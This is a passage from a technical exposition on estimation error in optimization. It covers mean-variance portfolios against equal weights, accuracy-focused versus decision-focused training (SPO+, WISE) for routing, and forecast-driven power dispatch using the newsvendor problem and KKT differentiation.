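The same formulas give the loss from each source of error. If the investor knew the average returns and had to estimate only S, she would lose 0.37 percentage points of the optimal 0.67. She would lose 3.47 points, about nine times as much, if she knew S and had to estimate only the average returns. If she had to estimate both, she would lose 7.79 points, much more than the sum of the separate losses, because errors in S⁻¹ multiply the errors in m̂.

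Chopra and Ziemba found a similar ratio by simulation in 1993. They calculated average returns, variances and covariances from ten years of monthly returns on ten randomly chosen Dow Jones stocks. They then introduced errors into these inputs and measured how much utility the resulting portfolios lost, with short sales not allowed throughout. Errors in average returns reduced utility over ten times as much as errors of the same relative size in variances, and over twenty times as much as those in covariances. The ratio is smaller for more cautious investors, whose portfolios depend less on estimated returns.

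Estimates of average returns are also harder to improve than estimates of covariances. An analyst can estimate covariances more precisely by switching from monthly to daily prices, but a more precise average requires more years of data, because the average return over a period depends only on the first and last prices. Kan and Zhou make this point about models with continuous trading, where the investor can learn the variance exactly but not the average.

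### Optimized against equal weights

An investor who splits her money equally among N assets uses no estimates, so an optimizer has no estimation errors to exploit, but she gives up whatever advantage a better mix would have had. DeMiguel and colleagues compared fourteen methods of portfolio choice with this rule on seven sets of monthly returns. The assets were mostly groups of shares, such as industries or national markets.

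For each method, they estimated the inputs from 120 months of returns, formed a portfolio, recorded its return in the next month, then moved the window forward by a month and repeated. They compared Sharpe ratios, utility and the amount of trading. For the plain mean-variance portfolio, the monthly Sharpe ratios in three of the datasets were:

| Assets | Optimized in hindsight | Optimized, in the following months | Equal weights |
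|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value, with four factor portfolios | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The figures in the first column come from fitting and evaluating the portfolio on the same full history. DeMiguel and colleagues treat them as free of estimation error, but reusing the data tends to inflate them, so the true best ratios were probably lower. The comparison between the other two columns doesn't have this problem, and equal weights had the higher Sharpe ratio in every dataset reported. In the international data, the optimized weight on the world index ranged from −80,009 to +256,461 per cent, partly because rescaling weights to add up to 100 per cent makes them very large when their raw sum is near zero.

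None of the other thirteen methods consistently beat equal weights either, although most were designed to deal with estimation error. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) replicated the comparison with the same strategies and found that equal weights were still hard to beat.

The N/(2gT) result explains much of this. Suppose the equal-weight portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of e, and the investor holds the right amount of it. Her utility falls short of the optimum by (θ² − e²)/(2g), however little data she has. The estimated portfolio falls short by N/(2gT) when S is known, so it wins on average only if

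T > N/(θ² − e²)

DeMiguel and colleagues used values typical of the US stock market, θ = 0.15 and e = 0.12. These values give 3,086 months, or 257 years, for 25 assets and twice as long for 50. Their calculations with S unknown also give more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50.

Equal weighting does well partly because optimizing can improve little on it for these assets. In a simulated market where one common factor drives all returns, the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.148, and equal weights on 25 assets already reached 0.145. When the simulation gave ten assets much more individual risk, the ratio for equal weights fell to 0.084, and the plain optimized portfolio beat equal weights with 360 months of data. The case for equal weights is therefore strongest for many broadly similar assets with short records, and they would be a poor choice for three very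 different assets with a long history.

### Constraints, better estimates and longer records

The most common remedy is to forbid short sales. This limits the damage directly, and it is also equivalent to changing the estimates. The resulting weights are the same ones the investor would choose without the rule if she first raised the estimated return of each asset she would otherwise sell short, just enough to bring its weight to zero. With short sales forbidden, the mean-variance portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in two of the six datasets for which DeMiguel and colleagues print results, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two.

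Ignoring the estimated returns worked better. The method that did best on Sharpe ratio minimized the portfolio's variance, using only S, and required each asset to have at least half the weight it would get under equal weighting. It beat equal weights in four of the six datasets, though again the difference was significant in only one. This fits the evidence that most of the harm comes from the estimated returns.

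More elaborate estimators had less effect. One that shrank the average returns towards a common value barely improved on the raw averages, because it still gave the raw averages too much weight. Kan and Zhou propose adding the estimated minimum-variance portfolio to the usual mix of riskless and risky assets, which spreads the estimation error over two risky portfolios instead of one. DeMiguel and colleagues found that this portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in one dataset, but chance could explain the difference. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* notes that the performance of such strategies depends on the sample size.

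Longer records reduce the noise but include older data. Broadie's *Computing Efficient Frontiers* describes this as a trade-off between estimation error and stationarity, meaning whether average returns and covariances stay the same over time. A 257-year sample would cover several different economies, so the 3,000-month figure is better read as a measure of how little ten years of data can support.

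An analyst could also train the return forecasts on portfolio results, minimizing regret instead of forecast error. Training for accuracy counts a one-point error equally in every asset, whereas regret weights the errors by S⁻¹. For two assets with a correlation of 0.99, regret penalizes an error in the difference between their returns 199 times as heavily as an equally large error that they share. A model with limited flexibility would then mainly fit the differences that the optimizer acts on.

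Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, give a two-asset example in which training the forecasting model on portfolio results leads to better weights. They use a slightly different utility, and the model wrongly assumes that the two assets' returns are uncorrelated. Fitted to the returns in the ordinary way, the model leads to weights of 0.21 and 0.42 even with unlimited data. Trained on portfolio results, it leads to the best weights, 0.04 and 0.41. When data are limited, however, its estimate of the portfolio's performance is more inflated than with ordinary fitting, because the training has tuned the weights to the same sample used to make the estimate.

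### Correcting the promised figure

If a formula gives the average disappointment, an analyst can subtract it from the prediction. In the example, the average disappointment should be N/(gT) = 6.94, and subtracting it from the predicted 4.14 per cent gives the correct −2.81. Iyengar and colleagues generalize this correction to a wide class of decisions fitted to data.

Their starting point is that each observation counts twice. A month in which one share did unusually well pulls the portfolio towards that share, and then the same month makes the portfolio look good in the evaluation. The criterion estimates this double effect for every observation, averages it and adds it back to the apparent cost. For a decision that directly minimizes average cost over n observations, without constraints, the correction is approximately

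Tr[I⁻¹J]/n

I is the curvature of the average cost around the best decision. When small changes in the decision raise that cost sharply, I is large and noise moves the decision less. J measures how much the slope of the cost varies from one observation to the next. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For the portfolio with known S, the function to minimize is negative utility, and its curvature is gS. Its slope at the best weights is m minus the month's returns, and this difference has covariance S. The correction is therefore Tr[(gS)⁻¹S]/T = N/(gT), which equals the average disappointment found above. The fitted parameters here are the N asset weights. The same formula gives the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models that penalizes each model for the number of parameters it fits.

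The paper also offers a variant, Parametric-OIC, which starts from the value the fitted probability model assigns to the decision. For this portfolio, it adds only N/(2gT), which accounts for the regret but not for the inflation of the promise, so half the disappointment remains.

Iyengar and colleagues show that constraints reduce the correction. In the portfolio problem, each weight held at zero removes one asset from the count. If a ban on short sales fixes 15 of the 25 weights at zero, the expected disappointment falls from 6.94 to 2.78 per cent a month. This assumes the ban would fix the same weights at zero in another sample, which is doubtful when the estimates are so noisy.

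The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeats sample splitting so that each part of the data is used once to test a decision fitted to the rest. These decisions are fitted to less data than the final one. With five parts, each portfolio in the example would use 96 months instead of 120, and the estimated result would be 0.87 percentage points too low. Leaving out one month at a time nearly removes this bias but requires solving the optimization 120 times, whereas the formula requires solving it only once.

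In a simulation with ten assets and 50 observations, the true bias of the plain optimized portfolio was 0.091 in units of its objective. The criterion overestimated the cost by 0.005, and five-part cross-validation overestimated it by 0.025. The criterion was the most accurate for three of the five ways of choosing the portfolio.

Correcting a portfolio's predicted performance can change which of several methods the investor prefers, though it does not change the portfolio's weights. In another test, Iyengar and colleagues chose how tightly to limit the weights. Choosing by the uncorrected prediction gave the best limit in 6 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 65 per cent for the corrected one. Ten-part cross-validation gave it in 63 per cent but took about ten times as much computing. With 40 assets, the corrected prediction also led to the best setting for a robust method that in effect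 penalizes large positions.

The correction is right only on average. In the 25-asset example, the uncorrected and corrected figures both vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The method also needs a smooth cost function and enough data to estimate its curvature. It does not apply directly to problems with linear costs, where the best decision jumps from one option to another instead of shifting gradually.

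Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, published in *Operations Research* in 2024, developed a correction for linear problems. In their opening example, 14 of 100 options are worth 1 each and the other 86 are worth −1. A planner measures each option three times, with an error variance of 2 per measurement, and adopts every option whose average measurement is positive. On average, the adopted options have an estimated total value of 18.36 but a true total value of 2.97. The correction gives an estimate of 2.95. Leaving out one measurement at a time gives −1.86, which would wrongly suggest adopting nothing, because choices based on two measurements are much worse than choices based on three.

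It works by measuring how fast the promise grows as the estimates become noisier. If all the errors became 1 per cent larger, the promise would rise by 1 per cent of the total error in the adopted options, since any options that switched in or out would have estimates near zero. That total error is the disappointment, so the growth rate of the promise equals the disappointment. The planner can therefore estimate the disappointment by adding a little artificial noise to the data, solving the problem again and measuring how much the promise rises.

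The same argument gives the right answer for the share portfolio. The inflation of the promise, N/(2gT), is proportional to the variance of the errors, so making the errors 1 per cent larger raises the inflation by about 2 per cent. Its growth rate is therefore twice N/(2gT), or N/(gT).

Gupta and colleagues prove their results for linear objectives with approximately normal errors. Their correction is most reliable when a problem has many uncertain quantities and changing one of them rarely alters much of the decision. They tested it on dispatching emergency medical services, using records of cardiac arrests in Ontario. As the problem grew but the data for each unknown stayed equally scarce, the correction's bias shrank towards zero, while the bias of cross-validation persisted.

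## Choosing a route from predicted travel costs

The remedies for projects and portfolios mostly take the forecasting model as given and adjust its output. A courier firm could instead change how it fits the model. Accuracy-focused training, the usual kind, minimizes forecast error, whereas decision-focused training minimizes the travel cost of the routes chosen using the forecasts. Researchers have proved that accuracy-focused training can nevertheless give better decisions when the model family contains the true model.

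Much of the dispute concerns one small test problem used in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017). A driver travels from the northwest corner to the southeast corner of a five-by-five grid of junctions joined by 40 roads. The driver may only move south or east, so there are 70 possible routes of eight roads each, and many of them share roads. The model forecasts the travel cost of each road.

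### Scoring a forecast by its route

Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed training the model on regret itself, c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c), where c lists the real costs and w(ĉ) is the route chosen from the forecast costs ĉ. They call it the SPO loss, after the title of their paper, and others call it the decision loss. Take two routes that truly cost 10 and 11, and compare two forecasts:

| Forecast for A and B | Squared error | Route chosen | Disappointment | Decision loss |
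|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | 4 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 8 | A | 2 | 0 |

The second forecast has twice the squared error but leads to the better route. It also leads to more disappointment, because the driver expects a travel cost of 8 but the actual cost is 10. The driver with the first forecast correctly expects a cost of 11, and may never learn that route A had a lower cost.

Training on the decision loss therefore reduces regret but not disappointment. Multiplying every forecast by ten doesn't change the route, so the training doesn't keep the forecasts on the scale of real costs. In an example very similar to Liu's two-route one, Elmachtoub and Grigas fit lines by minimizing the decision loss. The lines look nothing like the data but give the lower-cost road in all 20 recorded cases. A firm that also needs a budget could train on a mixture of decision loss and squared error,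 as they suggest, or forecast the budget separately.

The decision loss is also very hard to minimize. Fitting software usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's settings slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the forecast for B stays at 11 while the forecast for A rises from 8. The decision loss stays at 0 until A's forecast passes 11, then jumps to 1 and stays there. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the slope gives gradient descent no direction to move in.

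On the grid, the space of possible forecasts divides into 70 regions, one for each route, and the decision loss is constant within each region. Liu describes the task as classification, in which the model must place each day's conditions in the right region and some mistakes cause a larger loss than others. Even with two options and equally bad mistakes, finding the linear rule that makes the fewest mistakes can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

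### The case for accuracy

Least squares estimates the average cost of each road under the day's conditions, which is exactly what the optimizer needs. If the model family is well-specified, both kinds of training converge to the best routes as the amount of data grows without limit, but at different rates.

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) starts with a choice between two options, which here can be two routes. Let Y be half the difference between their costs. For a given condition x, the average of Y is x, and each recorded Y also contains random noise with variance σ². The condition x is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The best choice switches from one route to the other at x = 0. The analyst knows that the average of Y has the form x − θ but has to estimate θ, whose true value is 0. An estimate θ̂ moves the switch to x = θ̂ and leads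 to an average regret of θ̂²/2, since the driver chooses wrongly only when x is between 0 and θ̂, where the two routes cost nearly the same on average.

The least-squares method estimates θ from the average of x − Y over all n records. The error in that average has variance σ²/n, so the average regret is σ²/(2n).

Decision-focused training tries different switching points and keeps the one with the lowest recorded cost. Moving the switch from 0 to θ changes the choice only on the roughly nθ/2 trips in between. Noise on those trips changes the average recorded cost by an amount of order σ√(θ/n), while the real penalty is θ²/2. The search can't reliably reject a wrong θ until the penalty exceeds the noise, which happens when θ is of order n^(−1/3), so the regret shrinks like n^(−2/3). A record at x = 0.9 helps least squares locate θ as much as a record at x = 0.01, but it is useless for comparing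 two switching points near zero.

In a simulation with up to 2,048 records, Hu and colleagues found that regret shrank as n^(−1.02) with least squares and as n^(−0.67) when they minimized the decision loss directly.

Their general theorem covers any problem with linear costs and constraints, and it depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the probability that the best route beats the next best by less than δ shrinks like δ^α as δ gets smaller. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove these upper limits on how regret shrinks when the model is well-specified:

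| α | Accuracy-focused | Decision loss minimized directly | Records needed to cut these limits tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as many for both |
| 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | 10 times against 32 times |
| 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) | 5 times against 22 times |

The general exponents are (1 + α)/2 and (1 + α)/(2 + α). The two-route example has α = 1, as do many problems where average costs change smoothly with the conditions. Earlier theory allowed near-ties to be arbitrarily common (α = 0), which makes the two exponents equal. Hu and colleagues also prove that a method cannot guarantee a better rate than the slower one if it uses only the fact that the family contains the right decision rule. Least squares does better because it also uses the formula for the costs.

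In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion for smooth, nonlinear costs, such as those in some inventory problems. Regret shrinks like 1/n under both kinds of training, where n is the sample size, so they compare its whole distribution. With a well-specified model and enough data, regret is no more likely to exceed any given level under accuracy-focused training than under decision-focused training. A firm would therefore prefer accuracy-focused training whether it cares about the average result or about rare bad ones.

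The proof works because regret near the best decision is approximately a quadratic function of the errors in the model's parameters:

regret ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ₀)·H(θ̂ − θ₀)

Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ₀ the true value and H the curvature of the average cost. Both kinds of training give errors that are approximately normal around zero. Maximum likelihood, the accuracy-focused method in the paper, chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that in large samples its errors vary the least of any standard estimator's, in every direction. Less variation in θ̂ means less regret whatever H is, so maximum likelihood has the lower regret even though it doesn't use H in fitting.

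Decision-focused training can also overfit, because it also optimizes on a noisy sample. It keeps the decision rule with the lowest recorded cost, so on the training data that rule's cost is no higher than that of the truly best rule in the family. On new days, its average cost is at least as high as the best rule's. Smith and Winkler's inequality has the same form, but for projects instead of decision rules. The usual precautions against overfitting apply, such as regularization with a strength chosen on held-out data.

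The case for accuracy also has a practical side:

- The firm can use any forecasting method, including those that don't work by minimizing a single loss, and it can start from standard software.
- Dispatchers can inspect a forecast in minutes or euros and overrule it. They can also reuse it when a road closes or the destination changes, whereas decision-focused training tunes the forecast to one set of allowed routes.
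- Least squares can fit a road's forecast from the trips that used that road. The decision loss requires the cost of the best route on each past day, and so the cost of roads that nobody drove.

### When the model family is wrong

The results in favor of accuracy all assume a well-specified model. When the model is misspecified, some error always remains, and it matters which error training leaves. Least squares may put the switch between routes far from the correct point, as in Liu's example. Minimizing the decision loss directly converges to the best decision rule in the family.

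Elmachtoub and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that the order then reverses. As the data grow, each method's regret approaches a fixed level, and that level is never higher for decision-focused training than for the other method. A third method they consider fits no model of the uncertain quantity and chooses the decision with the lowest average cost over the records. It does worst of the three when the model is well-specified and best when it is misspecified.

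This result describes only the limit of unlimited data, where the slightest misspecification reverses which training method does better. No real model is exactly right, so taken literally the result would always favor decision-focused training. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) examine intermediate degrees of misspecification. They measure misspecification by δ, the extra cost that accuracy-focused training would still incur with unlimited data, and compare how likely each method's regret is to exceed various thresholds.

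When δ is large, decision-focused training is at least as good as accuracy-focused training at every threshold considered, apart from an error that vanishes as the amount of data grows. When the model is nearly right, which method is better depends on the threshold. With enough data, decision-focused training will almost certainly have lower regret than accuracy-focused training can achieve. But accuracy-focused training can be less likely to produce very large regrets.

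As a rough calculation, suppose accuracy-focused training adds a permanent regret of δ but reduces the regret from noise by k/n, where n is the number of records. Decision-focused training then does better on average once n exceeds k/δ. With k = 2, that takes 200 records if δ = 0.01 and 20,000 if δ = 0.0001. Like the theorems of 2023 and 2025, this calculation applies to smooth costs. It doesn't apply directly to routes, where the best decision changes abruptly.

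### The SPO+ loss

To train a routing model on decisions at all, the firm needs a loss with a usable slope. Elmachtoub and Grigas derive one by replacing regret with something larger that is easier to minimize. First subtract and add twice the forecast cost of the chosen route:

regret = (c − 2ĉ)·w(ĉ) + 2ĉ·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

The first term can only grow if the chosen route w(ĉ) gives way to whichever route w makes that term largest. The second can only grow if the truly best route w(c) replaces w(ĉ), because w(ĉ) has the lowest forecast cost of all. The result is the SPO+ loss:

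SPO+ = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c)

The training loss is never smaller than regret. It is also convex in the forecast, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. If the model is linear, the training problem is convex too.

The formula is easier to understand after a change of variable. Let d = 2ĉ − c, which equals c + 2(ĉ − c), the real costs plus twice the forecast error. Then

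SPO+ = d·w(c) − d·w(d)

This is the regret of taking the truly best route in an imaginary world where costs have moved away from the truth by double the forecast error. With real costs of 10 and 11:

| Forecast for A and B | Costs with the error doubled | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | 14 and 11 | 1 | 14 − 11 = 3 |
| 8 and 9 | 6 and 7 | 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| 10.4 and 10.6 | 10.8 and 10.2 | 0 | 10.8 − 10.2 = 0.6 |

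The third forecast picks the right route by only a small margin, so SPO+ still penalizes it. With two routes, the penalty disappears once the forecast difference in cost is at least half the real difference. The hinge loss, a standard tool for training classifiers, enforces a similar margin, and Elmachtoub and Grigas show that SPO+ reduces to it when the decision is yes or no.

The slope of SPO+ is 2[w(c) − w(d)], where each w is a list with a 1 for every road on the route and a 0 for every other road. Gradient descent therefore lowers the forecasts for roads that only the best route uses and raises them for roads that only the tempting route w(d) uses. In effect, training corrects the errors that the optimizer would exploit, or nearly exploit. Errors on roads in neither route don't affect the update.

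Minimizing SPO+ doesn't always minimize regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it does with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, provided that costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average and a single route is best under the average costs. Under symmetry, if the forecast equals the average cost m, the imaginary costs 2m − c have the same distribution as the real costs c. Each road is then on the best route equally often under the real and imaginary costs, so the average slope of the SPO+ loss is zero. Least squares reaches m even when costs aren't symmetric.

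Delays on real roads are often lopsided. Suppose B is 1 minute faster than A on 60 per cent of days and 10 minutes slower on the other 40 per cent, and the firm can't predict which kind of day it will be. B is then 3.4 minutes slower on average, and a forecast trained with least squares correctly leads the firm to choose A. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest when B is forecast to be half a minute faster, so training with SPO+ leads the firm to choose B however much data it collects.

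Hu and colleagues raise the related objection that the theoretical guarantee for SPO+ requires a well-specified model, and they expect least squares to do better in that case anyway. The argument for using SPO+ with a wrong model therefore depends mainly on experiments. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) later gave the first bounds, for two classes of problem, on how much data SPO+ needs to reduce regret.

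### Results on the grid

Elmachtoub and Grigas generated artificial travel costs for their grid. Each day has five conditions, drawn from normal distributions, and the cost of each road is

cost = [(s + 3)^degree + 1] × noise

where s is a scaled sum of some of the conditions, different for each road. The models forecast each cost as a linear function of the five conditions, so the degree controls how wrong they are. At degree 1, the linear model is exactly right, and a typical rise of one standard deviation in s raises the cost by 18 per cent. At degree 8, the same rise multiplies the cost by more than five, and no straight line can follow it.

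They trained on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 days, either without noise or with random changes of up to 50 per cent in either direction. They ran each setting 50 times, each time measuring regret on 10,000 new days as a share of the cost of the best routes. They compared SPO+ with least squares, a linear model fitted to minimize absolute error, and random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees.

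At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear methods performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when there was noise. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that SPO+ may overfit small, noisy samples. From degree 4 upwards, SPO+ generally did best. Random forests matched it only at 5,000 days, and with 1,000 days or fewer they were usually the worst of the four methods. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, Elmachtoub and Grigas write that linear models trained with SPO+ "tend to dominate random-forest algorithms" even when the true relationship is highly nonlinear.

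Hu and colleagues ran their own comparison on a grid of the same size, with costs of degree 5 and between 50 and 1,000 records. They trained three families of model with both least squares and SPO+:

| Model family | Which training gave lower regret |
|---|---|
| Linear in 31 terms that include the true formula | Least squares |
| Linear in the five conditions, so misspecified | SPO+, though its regret could still be high |
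| Kernel method, which can approximate any smooth curve | Least squares, only slightly worse than with the true formula |

The third row matters most for practice. A firm that suspects its linear model is wrong can change the loss or change the model, and here changing the model worked better. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because SPO+ with the kernel method was so slow that Hu and colleagues switched to a rougher training procedure above 500 records. The kernel method also suits smooth costs like these. The random forests in the earlier experiment were also flexible but did badly with the same amount of data. A flexible model makes decision-focused training unnecessary only if the firm has enough data to fit it well.

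In 2024 Mandi and colleagues published a survey of the field with a benchmark of seven decision problems. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, cite the survey as evidence that decision-focused methods made better decisions on held-out data than the usual two-stage approach in a variety of settings. Newer comparisons place more emphasis on the computation required for training. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, used the five-by-five grid again, with degrees of 1, 4 and 8. Their weighted form of least squares, which never solves a routing problem during training, beat the decision-focused methods at degree 1 and remained competitive at the higher degrees.

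### Training without repeated solving

Every SPO+ update must find the best route w(d) for a new set of imaginary costs d. With 1,000 recorded days and 100 passes through the data, training requires solving 100,000 routing problems. This is quick on a small grid, but optimizing one delivery round with hundreds of stops may take minutes. Where the best decision changes smoothly with the forecast, as in some power-dispatch problems, an analyst can differentiate through the optimizer, but that also requires solving the optimization problem at each step.

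One way to save time is to solve the problem occasionally and reuse the answers. Some methods store past solutions and search only those, while Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues reuse shadow prices. Suppose a firm assigns each parcel to one courier, and each courier has limited room. Solving the assignment once gives a shadow price for each courier's room, which is how much the total value would rise if that courier could take one more parcel. The firm can then subtract these prices from the forecast values and give each parcel to the courier with the highest adjusted value, which turns one large problem into many small ones.

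Picking the highest adjusted value still gives a loss with no slope. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues therefore use a softmax, which divides each parcel among the couriers and gives most of it to those with the highest adjusted values. A small change in a forecast then slightly changes the division, so gradient descent can train on the real value of the result. They recalculate the prices only occasionally. On assignment and knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit a limit), the method matched or exceeded the leading decision-focused methods while solving far fewer optimization problems and taking much less time to train. It also applies to shortest paths in principle, but they did not test this.

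Another approach finds the best route for each past day once, before training begins. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) takes this approach. Wan and Liu describe the method as comparing the known best solution with its immediate neighbors, which for a driver might be routes that leave the best one for a single detour. These comparisons are enough because, in a linear problem, a solution that is better than all its neighbors is also better than every other solution.

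Wan and Liu's own method needs no solutions at all. It relies on two properties of regret in linear problems. Multiplying all the forecasts by a positive number doesn't change the route, so only their proportions matter. Multiplying all the real costs by a positive number multiplies the regret by the same number, so mistakes on expensive days matter more. Their loss, called WISE, is

‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²

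where ‖c‖ is the length of the cost list, the square root of the sum of its squares. In practice, the analyst divides each day's costs by their length, weights the day by that length and runs an ordinary least-squares fit.

Suppose two roads cost 3 and 4 on a quiet day and 60 and 80 on a busy one. The cost vectors have lengths 5 and 100, and dividing each by its length gives 0.6 and 0.8 on both days. Choosing the wrong road costs a third more on either day, but this extra cost, the regret, is 1 on the quiet day and 20 on the busy one. WISE gives the busy day 20 times the weight, which matches the regret. Ordinary squared error penalizes the same percentage error 400 times as heavily on the busy day, so a few high-cost days can dominate the fit.

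With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the WISE forecast is proportional to the true average costs, so it leads to the best route even when delays are skewed. On the grid, WISE trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods. In a knapsack problem with 16 items, it did significantly better than both those methods and ordinary least squares when the training set was small and the model was not badly wrong.

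WISE contains no information about which routes exist. If it can perform about as well as SPO+ on the grid, then some of SPO+'s advantage over least squares may come from how the two methods weight expensive days rather than from information about the routes. This explanation fits Elmachtoub and Grigas's finding that least squares was sensitive to extreme costs at high degrees and the absolute-error model much less so. Experiments that compare a decision-focused method only with ordinary least squares could therefore exaggerate the benefit of training on decisions.

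The scaling also removes the units from the forecast, so a courier firm that trains with WISE gets a route but no estimate of the trip's cost. The firm has to fit a second model for the budget.

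## Dispatching power from forecasts of demand and wind

A power dispatcher mostly forecasts how much electricity customers will use and how much wind and solar plants will produce, whereas a courier firm forecasts costs. A forecast error leaves the grid with too much power or too little, and too little is far more expensive. It is therefore best to plan for more than average demand, and training a forecast on dispatch cost saves money partly because the forecast learns to predict that higher amount. This saving is unrelated to the optimizer's curse, and an ordinary forecast of the right percentile can achieve it too. What we can conclude from an experiment therefore depends heavily on whether it included such a forecast for comparison.

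### What a dispatcher decides

The day before delivery, the grid operator decides which plants to start and when, a problem called unit commitment. Large thermal plants are slow to start and must then stay on for a minimum time, so the operator can't easily change the plan later. Closer to delivery, the operator sets the output of the running plants to minimize total cost, a problem called economic dispatch. Supply must match demand, no line may carry more than its limit, and no plant can change its output faster than its ramp limit.

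The operator also arranges reserve in case the forecast is wrong. Spinning reserve is spare capacity on plants that are already running, and non-spinning reserve is capacity on plants that are off but can start quickly.

If demand is lower than forecast, the operator wastes some fuel or turns down wind farms. If it is higher, the operator has to start expensive plants at short notice or, at worst, cut customers off. Operators therefore adjust the forecasts by hand. *Application-Driven Learning* (Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues, 2021) quotes a report that operators of California's grid routinely raised the hour-ahead and 15-minute demand forecasts in 2019.

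### Why average demand is the wrong input

Suppose each missing unit of power costs 50 and each surplus unit costs 0.5. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, used these penalties in an experiment described below. Adding one unit to a schedule z saves 50 if demand turns out to be above z and costs 0.5 if it turns out to be below. The extra unit is worth adding as long as

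50 × P(demand > z) > 0.5 × P(demand < z)

The two sides are equal when P(demand < z) = 50/50.5 = 0.99. Without ramp limits, the best schedule is therefore the 99th percentile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, its 99th percentile is about 111.7. Scheduling 111.7 gives an average penalty of 6.7, compared with 101 for scheduling 100. A dispatcher who forecasts average demand perfectly but treats the forecast as exact therefore incurs about 15 times the lowest possible average penalty. The spread of demand matters as well as its average because the penalty changes slope at z, whereas the optimizer needed only average costs on the courier's roads.

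A forecaster can aim for a percentile directly by changing the measure of error. The pinball loss for a forecast q of the percentile τ is

τ(y − q) if demand y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

With τ = 50/50.5, the pinball loss multiplied by 50.5 is exactly the dispatch penalty. For a single hour without ramp limits, accuracy-focused training with the pinball loss is therefore the same as decision-focused training. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) uses a pinball loss over several percentiles for this reason, with extra penalties to stop the model from inflating every forecast.

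Percentiles are harder to use when one reserve has to cover many hours, because the forecaster has to know how errors in successive hours are related. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) shows that the right reserve is a percentile of the largest shortfall over the period. If reserve costs a tenth as much as a shortfall, the right percentile is the 90th. If errors were independent, a margin that covers each hour 90 per cent of the time would fail at least once on 92 per cent of days.

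The percentiles of forecast error also change over time. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that the spread of forecast errors and the size of the extreme ones vary across seasons and years in data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. A reserve based on past percentiles therefore needs regular recalibration.

### Training a forecast through the dispatch problem

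Ramp limits link the hours together, so a separate percentile for each hour no longer gives the best schedule. Donti and colleagues train a neural network on the cost of the whole day's schedule. For each day in the training data, their program goes through four steps:

1. The network forecasts the average demand in each of the 24 hours. The program treats real demand as normally distributed around that average.
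2. The optimizer finds the schedule with the lowest expected penalty that respects the ramp limits.
3. The program calculates the penalty of that schedule under the demand that actually occurred.
4. It adjusts the network's settings by gradient descent to lower that penalty.

The slope needed for the last step is the product of three others: penalty with respect to schedule, schedule with respect to forecast, and forecast with respect to settings. The second is hard to compute because the program finds the schedule by search rather than from a formula. But the best schedule satisfies a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (optimality) conditions, which the program can differentiate.

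A two-hour example shows how. Let a₁ = 100 and a₂ = 120 be the outputs the optimizer would choose without a ramp limit, each being the forecast average plus a safety margin. If output can rise by at most 10 between the hours, and the cost of missing each target is roughly quadratic, the problem is to minimize

½(z₁ − a₁)² + ½(z₂ − a₂)² subject to z₂ − z₁ ≤ 10

The ramp limit prevents the optimizer from reaching both targets. Let λ be its shadow price. The optimality conditions are

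z₁ − a₁ − λ = 0

z₂ − a₂ + λ = 0

z₂ − z₁ = 10

and their solution is z₁ = 105, z₂ = 115 and λ = 5. If the targets change by small amounts da₁ and da₂, the conditions must still hold, so

dz₁ − dλ = da₁

dz₂ + dλ = da₂

dz₂ − dz₁ = 0

Adding the first two equations and using the third gives dz₁ = dz₂ = (da₁ + da₂)/2, so raising either forecast by 1 raises the schedule by 0.5 in both hours. The program computes this by solving a few linear equations, without running the search again.

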